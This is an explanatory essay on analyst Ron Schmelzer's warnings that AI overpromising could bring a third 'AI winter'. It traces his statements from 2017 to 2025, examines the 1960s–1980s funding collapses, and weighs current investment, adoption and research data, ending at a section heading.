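# Ron Schmelzer on AI hype and the risk of another AI winter

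## Schmelzer's argument and where it was made

Ron Schmelzer is a technology analyst and entrepreneur who founded the AI research and training firm Cognilytica with Kathleen Walch in 2017. The two hosted a podcast, AI Today, for about eight years. Almost from the first episode, they told listeners that the AI industry habitually promises more than it can deliver, and that this had already led to two "AI winters", years-long periods when funding, interest and research fell sharply. They also repeatedly asked whether a third was coming.

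Schmelzer came to AI from the business software industry. According to Cognitive World's *Ron Schmelzer* page, he studied computer science and engineering at MIT, took an MBA at Johns Hopkins, and started several companies. These included ChannelWave, an enterprise software firm that raised more than $60 million in venture capital, and ZapThink, which analysed trends in corporate computing until Dovel Technologies bought it in 2011. The Org's *Ron Schmelzer* entry lists him as writing for TechTarget since 2017 and for Forbes since 2018. His background shows in his argument, which is about buyers, budgets and expectations and has little to do with algorithms.

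In September 2024 the Project Management Institute (PMI), the professional body for project managers, announced that it had bought Cognilytica and that both founders would join its staff (PMI, *Project Management Institute Leading the Transformation of the Project Management Profession*, 2024). The purchase included Cognilytica's main product, CPMAI, a method and certification for running AI projects. Schmelzer and Walch therefore have a commercial interest in part of what they say, because they warn that badly run AI projects disappoint people and also teach a way of running them better.

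### Winters and hype cycles

Fortune (2025) defines an AI winter as the stage in past AI hype cycles when enthusiasm waned and investment dried up. In *Implications for AI Research*, which compares the 1980s boom with the present one, Ted Senator adds that the busts hit research funding and research trends as well as commercial investment. So a fall in share prices or a bad year for start-ups would not amount to a winter if laboratories kept hiring and publishing.

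The "hype cycle" describes how expectations about a new technology change over time. Satell (2026), in *Why You Should NOT Become An AI Expert*, traces it to Jackie Fenn, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, who noticed the pattern in the 1990s. A technology appears, people talk it up beyond any realistic expectation, disappointment follows, and the technology makes progress and becomes productive only later.

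Gartner's hype cycle and the idea of an AI winter lead to different forecasts, though people often treat them as interchangeable. In the hype cycle, disappointment is a phase followed by recovery. An AI winter is a disappointment so deep that funders and researchers leave the field for years. Evidence that companies are disappointed with AI fits both, so it cannot by itself show that a winter is coming.

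Schmelzer and Walch call each rise and fall of interest in AI a "wave". They count two completed waves and consider the present one the third.

### The statements in order

The earliest statement is *The AI Winters*, the fifth episode of the AI Today Podcast. It probably dates from 2017, since the podcast launched that year, according to AI & Data Today's *AI Today Podcast* listing, and came out weekly. The episode's published description consists almost entirely of questions. Will AI become "an entrenched reality", or will there be another winter? Is the industry still overpromising? Does it depend too much on single sources of funding that could disappear once people see AI's limits? Or are expectations more sensible this time, and are companies rich enough to withstand a fall in interest? The hosts thus considered both sides from the start, and the description leaves the matter open.

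Writing alone in a Forbes column, Walch asked much the same question and made an argument that overlaps with the podcast's. *AI Winter Coming?*, a short summary by another organisation, outlines the column. The first wave of AI stalled in the mid-1970s because computers were too weak to deliver what researchers had promised. The second faded because storage was still expensive in the 1980s, which held back expert systems, programs meant to automate the decisions of human specialists. Storage is now cheap, and data and computing power are abundant.

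This account puts more weight on hardware than Schmelzer and Walch do in their later joint writing, where overpromising is the main cause. The two explanations are compatible, since a promise is only excessive relative to what current machines can do, but they have different implications for the third wave. If weak hardware ended the first two waves, cheap storage and fast chips are a real reason to expect this one to last. They offer much less protection if the cause was inflated promises, because promises can grow as fast as hardware improves.

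Schmelzer and Walch discussed AI winters again as guests on AI with AI, a podcast from the American research organisation CNA. The description of the episode, *AI Today, Tomorrow, & Forever*, lists AI winters alongside business trends and the importance of education.

The tone was sharper by 29 December 2021, the date of the AI Today Podcast's *AI Failure Series* (2021) episode on overpromising and underdelivering. In its description, the hosts ask why "we keep making the same mistakes" that led to two previous AI winters. They still phrase this as a question, but they assume that the industry is repeating those mistakes.

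Their fullest treatment of the subject appears to be the AI Today Podcast's *Is the next AI Winter approaching?* (2022), a 42-minute episode of 19 May 2022. According to its description, Schmelzer and Walch discuss three main reasons for a winter:

- a decline in investment
- a decline in interest
- a decline in research

If an AI winter is a period in which investment, interest and research all fall, those declines make up the winter and cannot also be "reasons" for it. The list works better as a set of signs to look for, with overpromising as the suspected cause. Read this way, it is the most useful thing in the early episodes, because all three signs can be measured.

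In December 2022, the hosts defined "AI winter" for beginners in an episode of the AI Today Podcast's *AI Glossary Series* (2022). Its description repeats the May description's wording that AI, like all technologies, is "not immune" to hype, plateau and decline. Both descriptions loosely use "AI winters" for whole waves, including the rise, although the term ordinarily refers only to the decline.

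Schmelzer's next statement came well into the boom in generative AI, which produces text and images on request. On 11 September 2024, he and Walch opened the eighth season of the AI Today Podcast with *Is the Mood Turning Against AI?* (2024). They said they would share both positive and negative articles, and they left the verdict to their listeners. The show notes link to some of each. The negative headlines are about generative AI sliding into the "trough of disillusionment" (Gartner's name for the low point of the hype cycle) and companies growing sceptical of the return on their spending. The positive links include business surveys, one of which found that 74% of organisations saw a return on generative AI within a year.

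After the move to PMI, Schmelzer took the argument to a new audience, project managers. In *Why Most AI Projects Fail*, published in December 2024, Schmelzer and Walch (2024) listed ten mistakes, the last of which was overpromising. They state outright what the podcast descriptions had mostly implied, that overpromising and underdelivering was "the primary problem" behind earlier AI winters. They also extend the idea of a winter from the industry to individual projects, asking readers whether they want their own AI projects "to go into hibernation".

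In June 2025, Walch and Schmelzer (2025) made the same argument at greater length in *The Most Dangerous Mistake in AI Projects*. They retell the history of broken promises and lost funding in one paragraph, as a lesson for people planning a project, and do not ask whether the industry faces a third winter. This appears to be Schmelzer's most recent published version of the argument.

Listings for the AI Today Podcast show Schmelzer as co-host into July 2025 and Walch hosting alone by late October. In a November 2025 commentary for Fortune, *Why your AI projects keep failing*, Walch (2025) wrote that virtually every organisation is trying AI and very few are seeing the payoff. In July 2026 Walch recorded an episode looking back over the show's history. The episode's description on AI & Data Today lists expectations, data, governance and business alignment among the problems that have not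 gone away, but does not mention AI winters.

The warning has changed, mainly in scope. Between 2017 and 2022, Schmelzer and Walch asked about the future of the whole field. From late 2024, they advised managers on how to keep a single project from failing, using the earlier AI winters as a cautionary tale. The change of employer probably explains much of this, since PMI's readers run projects and do not allocate venture capital.

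Schmelzer's view of AI's staying power may also have shifted. In a March 2025 interview on PMI's podcast Projectified, he said that until 2022 only highly skilled specialists were really building AI systems, and that since then anybody could make and use them. He said AI was working its way into every project and process, and that "pretty much wherever AI can be used, it looks like it will be used." That comes close to answering the question from episode 5 by saying that AI is becoming entrenched. *Critical Planning with Ron Schmelzer and Kathleen Walch*, a joint interview on Pondering AI from after the acquisition, also includes "why you can't sit AI out" among its topics.

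### The argument in steps

Schmelzer has not set out his whole argument in one place, but it can be pieced together from the joint articles, the episode descriptions and the 2025 interview. It has four steps.

**Promises exceed what the technology can do.** Walch and Schmelzer say this starts in an ordinary planning meeting. Vendors are "promising the moon", the people paying for the project want to hear it, and the project leader describes fast, dramatic results. They suggest that AI is especially prone to this because it seems futuristic, and people who see a machine do something humanlike imagine that it can do much more. Narrow projects then expand to include problems that even advanced researchers struggle with.

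Schmelzer gave a more technical reason on Projectified. Conventional software is deterministic, meaning the same input gives the same output, so a team can build a feature, test it and declare it finished. An AI system learns its behaviour from imperfect data and is probabilistic, so the same input may give different outputs. A change in the data can stop a chatbot from working acceptably even when nobody has changed its functions. Schmelzer added that language models become less reliable the further people take them from what they were trained to do. A manager who plans an AI project like a website launch will therefore promise more reliability than the system can supply, even without meaning to exaggerate.

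**Buyers and funders are disappointed.** In Walch and Schmelzer's account, this takes six months, and by then the "revolutionary" system can barely handle basic tasks. They argue that experience and money don't protect a company, and cite Walmart, the health-care company Olive and Tesla as examples.

**Funders withdraw.** As evidence for this step, Walch and Schmelzer recall that governments in the 1950s paid for work on automatic translation and autonomous flight, and that funding dried up when the results fell short. Their dates are imprecise. They put the loss of funding in the 1960s and the second cycle in the 1990s, while Walch's Forbes column, as summarised, has the first wave stalling in the mid-1970s and the second in trouble in the 1980s. This step also depends on how concentrated the funding is, because far fewer funders have to be disappointed before the total falls if a handful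 of backers supply most of the money than if many companies pay for AI out of their own profits.

Schmelzer and Walch name a decline in research as part of a winter, but neither their articles nor the episode descriptions explain how it comes about. The obvious explanation is that grant programs and corporate laboratories lose their budgets, which fits Senator's observation that busts reach research funding. Fortune reports that academic research has also sometimes helped set off a winter by exposing the limits of a technique. By its account, this happened together with a failure of real-world adoption in most past cases. Of these two triggers, Schmelzer's version includes only the failure of adoption.

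The argument is weakest between its second and third steps. A failed project disappoints the people who paid for it, but a winter happens only if funders in general conclude that AI is not worth backing. Walch said on Projectified that Cognilytica had been looking at AI projects since 2017 and that more than 80% of them were failing. Yet in October 2025, when Fortune considered the possibility of a winter, investment in AI data centres was soaring. If the failure rate has been anywhere near that high, investment can boom for years while most projects fail, and something more must happen before funders pull out.

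### What Schmelzer predicts and what he only asks

Schmelzer and Walch assert that there have been two AI winters, that overpromising was the main cause of both, that people in the industry are still overpromising, and that this wrecks individual projects. They raise a third winter only as a question. Their strongest claim about it is "not immune," which means only that one is possible. None of the episode descriptions or joint articles gives a date or probability for a third winter, or a threshold at which they would say it had begun.

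Schmelzer's warning is therefore conditional. The industry risks another AI winter if it keeps promising too much. Nine years of growth since episode 5 do not refute that claim, and a crash next year would do little to confirm it unless overpromising caused the crash. The testable parts are his account of the two earlier winters, the three signs, and the link from failed projects to lost funding.

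## What the two earlier AI winters show

In their joint articles, Schmelzer and Walch blame the two winters on overpromising. According to *AI Winter Coming?*, Walch's earlier Forbes column blamed weak computers and costly storage. The historical record partly supports both explanations, but it also points to changes in government policy and the computer market. There is also some doubt that the 1970s winter happened.

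### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

The first large loss of funding hit machine translation. In 1964 the US National Academy of Sciences formed the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to advise the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation, which had been funding translation projects for about a decade. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) put the government's spending at some $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996) rechecked the committee's accounts in *ALPAC* and thought the true figure for American research on machine translation was nearer $12–13 million. The larger total included foreign work, conferences and probably a good deal of computer equipment.

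The committee found the results poor. In tests on physics texts, people reading raw machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people reading human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Editors could correct the output, but the edited translations cost the US Air Force $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 for contract translators. The committee also found no shortage of human translators.

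The committee also described how early demonstrations had raised hopes. In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed a program translating a few simple, selected sentences. Its output read better than four newer systems' translations of a real scientific article ten years later. The committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Schmelzer and Walch similarly warn project managers against assuming that a system that does one impressive thing can do many others.

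According to Hutchins, the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation for about twenty years. But the decline had already begun, as Georgetown received no funding after 1963 and projects at three other universities ended between 1962 and 1964. Two other projects survived into the 1970s. The committee's chairman still supported research in the wider field, recommending $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language by computer.

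This episode fits Walch and Schmelzer's story of broken promises fairly well, and probably explains why they date the first loss of funding to the 1960s, but it affected only one branch of AI. More modest promises might have kept the agencies from spending so much, but they would not have made the translations good enough or cheap enough to keep buying.

### The Lighthill report and DARPA's cuts

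The usual dates for the first winter are later, from 1974 to 1980 in Wikipedia's *AI winter*, and the usual account begins in Britain. The Science Research Council, which funded university science there, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of AI. Lighthill spent two months on the survey. The council published it with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues.

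Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read printed characters. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, "building robots", was supposed to connect the two, and covered devices that imitate human abilities without doing a useful job. Lighthill saw respectable progress in automation and brain research, despite many disappointed hopes. Progress on robots had been worse, and he doubted there were good reasons to fund that work.

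One of the technical obstacles was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that looks for a mathematical proof must choose among several moves at each step. If there are ten choices each time, a proof of *d* steps may require a search through 10<sup>*d*</sup> sequences, and a computer 1,000 times faster can search only three steps deeper in the same time. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) quotes Lighthill as writing that the explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power". This weakens the hardware explanation of the first winter, because although the computers of the day were weak, much faster ones would not have rescued these search methods.

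The report was less independent than it looked. Agar, who worked from Lighthill's papers, shows that the research council gave Lighthill some initial direction. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further in his 2023 *Communications of the ACM* column, *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, saying the council wanted grounds for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. The report had a large effect in Britain. A later overview attached to it describes a "massive loss of confidence" among academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next major programme grew out of a meeting in September 1982.

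The main funder in the United States was the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), later DARPA. By some accounts it spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, mostly at MIT and Stanford, and it asked for no specific results. Haigh reports that in 1973 Congress barred the agency from funding work without a direct military purpose, because legislators worried during the Vietnam era that the military had too much power over university research. Haigh does not say how large the resulting cuts to AI were, and considers it unclear whether Lighthill's report influenced American funders at all.

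The 1973 law applied to the agency's research in general, so it would presumably have limited open-ended AI work even if researchers had promised less. It is better evidence for another worry Schmelzer and Walch raised in the fifth AI Today episode, that AI depended too much on single sources of funding.

### Was there a first winter?

Haigh argues that there was no general AI winter in the 1970s. The main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, when the winter should have been at its worst. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978. In Google's word counts for English-language books, "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common through the 1970s,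 after a pause in the mid-1960s, a period historians usually describe as a golden age.

These figures measure interest rather than funding. Joining an interest group is easy, so membership could grow even while the main laboratories faced deep cuts. Haigh accepts that a few elite sites may have suffered, and suggests that their researchers shaped the collective memory because they gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Senator, by contrast, keeps the conventional account, in which the first winter ran from the mid-1970s to 1980. Galanos (2023) questions the habit of dividing AI's history into winters and summers.

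If an AI winter requires funding, interest and research all to fall, this evidence suggests the 1970s were not one, because interest rose. Britain may have had something close to a winter. Elsewhere, the evidence suggests that funding fell suddenly at a few laboratories while the field grew.

### The expert-systems boom

There is much less dispute about the second winter. It followed a boom in expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules and used a separate program, the inference engine, to apply them. An invented example for a computer manufacturer needs only two rules:

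1. If an order includes a disk drive but no controller for it, add a controller.
2. If an order includes a controller but the cabinet has no free slot, add a second cabinet.

If a customer orders a disk drive and a computer whose cabinet is full, the first rule applies and the inference engine adds a controller. That makes the second rule apply, so the engine adds a cabinet. The system reaches the right conclusion by chaining the two rules, even though nobody wrote a rule connecting disk drives to cabinets.

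Chaining also made the systems hard to maintain. If the manufacturer brings out a drive with a built-in controller, the first rule becomes wrong and wrongly triggers the second, so customers get cabinets they don't need. Someone has to notice the error, trace it to the first rule and rewrite that rule without breaking others. "Knowledge engineers" did this work by interviewing specialists, drafting rules and running test cases to find faults.

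The best-known commercial expert system, XCON, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, a 2024 column for Communications of the ACM, Haigh reports that its first release had 480 rules, and that DEC claimed savings of more than $40 million a year from XCON and a related system. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Other companies also found that they had to hire AI specialists for software meant to replace experts, and a shortage of these specialists had driven up their wages.

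This fits poorly with Walch's point about storage. A few hundred rules need little storage, and Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford researcher who did most to promote expert systems, insisted that a few hundred were enough to match a professional. The main expense was skilled labour. Senator likewise names the cost of acquiring and maintaining knowledge as a central weakness, along with brittleness, since the systems became unreliable at the edges of what their rules covered. Even a working system might save little, because diagnosis, for example, is a small part of a doctor's job.

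### The 1984 warning and the collapse

Senator cites estimates that investment in expert systems was around $1 billion in 1985. Governments spent heavily too. Japan's Fifth Generation project, an attempt to build computers that people could use in ordinary language, alarmed American politicians, and Feigenbaum campaigned for a national response. DARPA started its Strategic Computing programme in 1983, promising Congress direct military applications such as self-driving vehicles. Britain and Europe launched their own programmes.

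Some researchers saw the danger, and a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence discussed "The Dark Ages of AI". Wikipedia credits the warning to two leading researchers, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky, and describes the winter they feared as a chain reaction in which pessimism among AI researchers would spread to the press, funders would make severe cuts, and serious research would end. Haigh quotes the panel's chair, Drew McDermott of Yale, who set out a worst case for the next five years in which the vehicles fail, the Japanese project achieves nothing, every start-up folds, and researchers rename their projects to avoid the word AI.

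McDermott called this scenario unlikely, but much of it came true:

- **Lisp machines.** Several firms sold expensive workstations designed to run Lisp, the programming language of most AI research. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo overtook them at far lower cost, and Wikipedia dates the collapse of the market to 1987.
- **Strategic Computing.** Speech recognition went well, but other projects disappointed. At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle, and it later redirected its computing research to high-performance numerical work. Haigh adds that Reagan-era budget cuts contributed.
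- **The Fifth Generation.** According to Wikipedia, the project's original goals quietly disappeared in the 1990s.

The fall of the Lisp machines reverses the hardware explanation, because here computers that were cheap and good destroyed part of the AI industry.

The wider decline was deep and long. In *Between the Booms*, another Communications of the ACM column, Haigh reports that attendance at AI conferences dropped sharply from its 1986 peak, bottomed out around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s. Start-ups could not raise money, and research grants became harder to get. Investment, interest and research all fell, which meets the definition of a winter. The fall was uneven, though. Haigh has seen no evidence that universities dropped their AI courses. Companies kept using rule-based automation under the name "business logic", and in South Korea AI funding and publications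 rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

The 1984 warning resembles Schmelzer's but was more specific. McDermott named the projects that might fail and gave a five-year period. His warning came true, but one correct warning is little evidence of how often such warnings come true.

### How far the parallel with language models goes

Senator compares the expert-systems boom directly with the present one, which rests on large language models. Both technologies capture human knowledge, both need specialised hardware, and both came to dominate research as well as business. Eight papers at the association's first conference, in 1980, had "expert" or "expert system" in their titles. At the 2025 conference 264 titles mentioned large language models, up from two in 2023. (The early conferences were much smaller, so the raw numbers exaggerate the contrast with 1980.)

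The differences may matter more. Language models learn from text on the internet, so nobody has to interview specialists and write rules by hand. Their knowledge is much broader, but nobody has checked it and it is hard to inspect. Manufacturers made few Lisp machines, mainly for research laboratories, whereas some of the world's richest companies make today's AI chips, which are part of general computing infrastructure. Commercial investment is also far larger. In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, a 2025 Communications of the ACM column, Haigh adds that governments funded most twentieth-century AI and it was rarely used outside the laboratory, while investors fund today's AI and big technology companies use it widely.

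The labour cost that was the main reason expert systems failed therefore does not apply in the same form today, and a single government decision would do less damage now. But investors can also lose confidence, and because spending is larger, more of it could be cut.

Senator thinks a boom can end in disillusionment, realism or "explosion." Disillusionment means that funders leave, as they did with expert systems. Realism means that expectations settle gradually and the technology becomes one tool among many. Explosion means that the technology justifies the excitement and transforms the world. Senator hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely outcome, but does not rule out explosion.

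### What two cases can show

Inflated promises came before both AI winters. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that machines would be able to do every job in an organisation in "much less than 25 years". Senator, like Schmelzer and Walch, concludes that researchers brought on the 1980s winter by letting excitement override careful analysis.

But overpromising is hard to separate from technical failure, because people usually recognise a promise as excessive only after the technology falls short. If researchers had promised less, expert systems would still have been costly to maintain, Sun would still have undercut the Lisp machines, and Congress would probably still have restricted military research funding. However, less money would have flowed in, and fewer companies would have bought systems they could not maintain. Overpromising probably made the falls bigger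 but was not enough to cause them.

The other difficulty is selection. Hype came before the winters, but a forecast depends on how often hype leads to a winter, and that requires counting the booms that did not collapse. Haigh offers a close comparison from the same period in relational databases, which store information in linked tables. They also began as a bold idea that many thought impractical, and went from impressive prototypes to start-ups with close ties to universities. The database companies thrived, and one of them, Oracle, became one of the world's most successful businesses. Haigh also notes that overoptimistic predictions about computer graphics and scientific computing eventually came true. Since the successes were hyped too, hype cannot be what distinguished them from the failures. In Haigh's comparison, the difference was whether ordinary companies could use the product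 without an expensive team of specialists.

The two winters are a small sample, and they were not independent, because they shared a field, a leading funder and several laboratories. If Haigh is right about the 1970s, there was only one full winter. The internet is another reason not to read too much into this history, since Senator counts it as a boom that met its expectations despite "growing pains" after the hype of the late 1990s.

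## What investment, interest and research show now

In May 2022, when Schmelzer and Walch named declining investment, interest and research as reasons for an AI winter, investment was already falling. ChatGPT came out six months later, but the boom didn't show in yearly investment totals for more than a year after that. As of late 2026, AI attracts far more money than in 2022, more people use it, and research shows no sign of shrinking. But many of the people who finance and buy AI have become more doubtful about it.

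### Investment

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly compilation of AI statistics, gives worldwide corporate investment in AI since 2013. The total combines private funding (such as venture capital), mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings.

| Year | Total ($ billion) | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 360.7 | +63% |
| 2022 | 253.3 | −30% |
| 2023 | 201.0 | −21% |
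| 2024 | 253.0 | +26% |
| 2025 | 581.7 | +130% |

Investment fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, so Schmelzer and Walch were right to worry about it at the time. ChatGPT did not reverse the fall immediately, as investment in 2023 was the lowest of these five years. Few people would call 2022 and 2023 an AI winter, though, which suggests that a large drop in this total does not by itself amount to one.

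Venture funding across all industries reached a record $510 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Riley's *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half* (2026). In the third quarter, AI start-ups received $102 billion of the $159 billion in venture funding worldwide, or 64%, according to Crunchbase data in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). Total funding was 25% lower than in the second quarter, and AI's share had also fallen. At the third-quarter rate, AI start-ups would still raise about $408 billion in a year, compared with the $345 billion of private AI investment that Stanford HAI counts for all of 2025, although the two databases may not cover the same deals.

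Quarterly totals swing widely because a few companies raise so much of the money. KPMG's *Q1'26 Venture Pulse* (2026) shows that five American companies raised $188.6 billion in the first quarter, including $122 billion for OpenAI alone. KPMG's regional figures imply a world total of about $330 billion, so those five received more than half. Funding was more widely spread by the third quarter, when a record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each and together accounted for about a third of the total. In 2017 Schmelzer and Walch worried that AI relied on too few funders. Concentration among recipients is a different weakness, but it also means that a handful of decisions can change the total substantially.

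Spending on AI products and equipment is much larger than investment in AI companies. In May, Gartner (2026) forecast that this spending would reach $2.59 trillion in 2026, up 47%, and $3.49 trillion in 2027. More than half of the 2026 figure is for infrastructure such as servers and chips, while AI models account for about $33 billion. Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock said that technology companies and hyperscalers (the largest cloud-computing firms) had driven most spending so far, and that other businesses had yet to spend heavily.

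Schmelzer's argument begins with disappointed corporate customers, but if they pay for only a modest part of the boom, their disappointment will not quickly reduce total spending. The hyperscalers would have to conclude from it that future demand will not justify the data centres they are building.

### How far away is a 50% fall?

In *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Grunewald (2023) defined an AI winter as a fall of at least 50% in annual global AI investment. Grunewald put the chance of one by 2030 at 5%.

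Investment would have to fall by about $291 billion, half of the 2025 total, to meet the definition of a winter. A return to the 2024 total of $253 billion would be a 57% fall and would count as one. Even if investment fell to $291 billion, it would still be higher than in any year except 2021 and 2025. The fall from 2021 to 2023 missed the threshold by about $21 billion.

The mix of deals makes the threshold even easier to cross. Mergers and acquisitions made up 37% of the 2025 total, and much of that money goes to a company's previous owners and funds no new research. If these deals stopped completely and private funding fell by a quarter, total investment would fall by 52%, yet AI companies would still raise more private money than in any year before 2025.

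The result can also depend on the version of the data. Grunewald mentioned an apparent 49% fall in corporate AI investment from 2014 to 2015, which would almost have counted as an AI winter, but Stanford HAI's current figures show a rise of about a third between those years.

A commenter on the post objected that the dot-com crash would probably have met the same definition, even though internet use kept growing. The commenter put the chance of a 50% fall in AI investment above 30%, but thought an "AI autumn" more likely, with steady investment, wide use and slower technical progress. Grunewald agreed that the definition was loose and said this was deliberate, because the post was answering someone who predicted a winter and a loose definition gave that prediction the best chance of being right.

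Grunewald's 5% forecast dates from March 2023 and is not a current estimate. It now looks too low for the event it describes, a 50% fall in investment, because investment has since risen sharply and could halve just by returning to its 2024 level. A real winter, with interest and research falling too, must be less likely than a 50% fall in investment alone.

### What fund managers expect

Investors' opinions have turned more sharply than the totals. John (2026), in *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, reports on Bank of America's November survey of 169 fund managers, who manage $461 billion. A record 38% said companies were investing too much. Stringham (2026), in *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it*, describes this as a net figure, which normally means the share saying "too much" minus the share saying "too little". Of the managers surveyed,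 52% expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months.

The managers acted on these doubts. In October, the share holding more technology stock than their benchmark exceeded the share holding less by 37 percentage points. In November the gap fell to 12 points, the biggest monthly drop since June 2006. *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026), a report by HedgeCo Insights, also reports that 16% of managers wanted companies to increase capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020.

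This comes closer than any other current evidence to the third step of Schmelzer's argument, in which funders withdraw, but it still falls well short of a withdrawal. On balance the managers still favoured technology shares, only 3% predicted a recession, and they held very little cash. The 52% is the share of managers who expect a cut, not the probability of one, and a small cut by a single company would prove them right. A manager can also think that AI works well but that companies are building too many data centres to earn their money back.

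Earlier warnings show how hard it is to time a downturn. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?* (October 2025) noted that the Bank of England and the International Monetary Fund had just warned of an AI bubble. Venture funding then reached a record in the first half of 2026. The warnings were not followed by an immediate fall, though they may still turn out to be right.

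### Interest

"Interest" can mean that people use AI or that they are enthusiastic about it, and the two have moved in different directions.

AI use is growing. Stanford HAI reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, and 70% used generative AI in at least one business function. Generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. The United States attracted 83% of private AI investment in 2025 but ranked 24th for adoption, at 28.3%.

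These percentages are a poor measure of how much people depend on AI, because a company counts as a user even if only one department drafts advertisements with a chatbot. In 2025, the share of organisations using AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, was still below 10% in nearly every business function.

Enthusiasm among business customers has cooled. Goldman (2025), in *We're not in an 'AI winter'*, described companies questioning the return on their spending and projects stuck in "pilot purgatory", where trials never lead to regular use. Rowan Curran, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Goldman that clients were adjusting their plans after inflated promises, not pulling back. Steve Hall of the advisory firm ISG thought the trials were sensible testing before a larger commitment. Both work for firms that advise companies on technology, so they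 have some reason to be optimistic.

Spending over the following year fits Curran's description better than it fits a retreat. Goldman's article cited a Gartner forecast that AI spending would pass $2 trillion in 2026. By January Gartner expected $2.53 trillion, and by May $2.59 trillion. In the January release Gartner also placed AI in the "trough of disillusionment" for all of 2026, so it expected customers to be disappointed even as spending grew by more than 40%.

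Stringham, a consultant who helps mid-sized companies adopt AI, thinks it is a mistake to put all of AI at one point on the hype cycle, because AI powers many tools at different stages. Companies may be disillusioned with the chatbot licences they bought for all their staff while excitement about agents is still rising. If so, new products can continue to attract money after older ones have disappointed buyers.

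Public worry that AI is advancing too quickly is different from the complaint that AI doesn't work, which is what Schmelzer's argument is about. Public opposition could still cause a winter in a different way, by leading to restrictions that reduce investment.

### Research

Research is the hardest of the three signs to measure. Stanford HAI counts 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and reports that uploads to Hugging Face, a similar site for AI models and data, have tripled since 2023. These figures are a weak measure of research because many uploads are probably small changes to existing models, and AI tools make them easier to produce. Uploads could keep rising even if laboratories cut staff.

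Budgets are a better guide, because researchers leave a field when nobody will pay them. The evidence suggests that budgets are growing. Eight companies raised $3 billion or more in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times, and the most common types were data-centre companies and frontier AI laboratories, which develop the most advanced models. One laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, raised $5 billion. Stanford HAI also found that leading AI companies were spending much more on computing power.

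But the three signs are not independent, because so much research now takes place inside companies that depend on investors' money. If investment fell far enough, some research would fall with it. Half of all venture capital in the third quarter went to companies founded since 2022, and young companies seldom have much other income.

### Why better AI can still disappoint buyers

Schmelzer assumes that AI systems disappoint customers because they do less than vendors promised. Systems that work and keep improving can also disappoint customers, because a large gain on one task may be a small gain for the whole company.

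In studies that Stanford HAI collected, AI made customer-support staff about 15% more productive and software developers 26% more productive, and it raised marketing output by half. Evidence of gains across the whole economy is still early and mixed. One reason is that a large gain in one job can save a company little overall. If customer-support wages are 10% of a company's costs and AI makes the support staff 15% more productive, they can do the same work in about 13% fewer hours. That saves at most 1.3% of the company's costs, before it pays for the AI, and only if it cuts the hours or finds other useful work for the staff.

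If a better model then doubles the productivity gain to 30%, the saving rises to about 2.3%. An executive who expected AI to transform the company will still be disappointed. To save much more, the company would have to use AI in many departments or reorganise its work, which is slower and harder than buying licences. This fits Lovelock's explanation that technology chiefs struggle to prove AI is worth the money because most organisations choose small projects with small improvements in efficiency.

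Expectations also rise as the technology improves. Curran complained that vendors had marketed AI agents as if every employee needed one immediately. If promises grow as fast as capability, customers can be as disappointed with a strong system as they were with a weak one.

Investors have another problem, because most generative AI tools are free or nearly free, and much of the benefit goes to users. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, up from $112 billion a year earlier. A product can therefore be popular and useful without earning enough to justify what investors spent on it.

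This is an important difference from expert systems, which customers gave up partly because they cost so much to maintain. Someone who finds a cheap chatbot useful has no reason to stop using it if investors lose money on it.

### A market fall without a research winter

Share prices reflect expected profits, so they could fall a long way without causing an AI winter. If investors decide that data centres will earn less than they had hoped, AI companies lose value that day, but their models work as well as before and their researchers still have jobs.

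The damage would spread if companies could no longer pay for their plans. Fund managers in the Bank of America survey named hyperscalers' bonds as the most likely source of a credit crisis, according to the HedgeCo Insights report. If lenders demanded higher interest, hyperscalers might order fewer chips and postpone new data centres. Laboratories that rent computing power from them could then face higher prices or tighter limits, and those that depend on new funding might have to lay off researchers, which would start to turn a market fall into a research winter.

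Several things could stop it before then. The largest technology companies can fund research with profits from other businesses. Existing data centres would keep running, and if demand for them fell, computing power might become cheaper for universities and small laboratories. Customers who find AI useful would keep paying for it, which would support at least some further development.

If a hyperscaler announced lower capital spending, that alone would therefore be weak evidence of a winter, especially after such rapid growth. The evidence would be much stronger if research budgets fell for several years, laboratories closed and researchers moved to other fields, as happened after the expert-systems boom.

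## Schmelzer's advice and the evidence from failed projects

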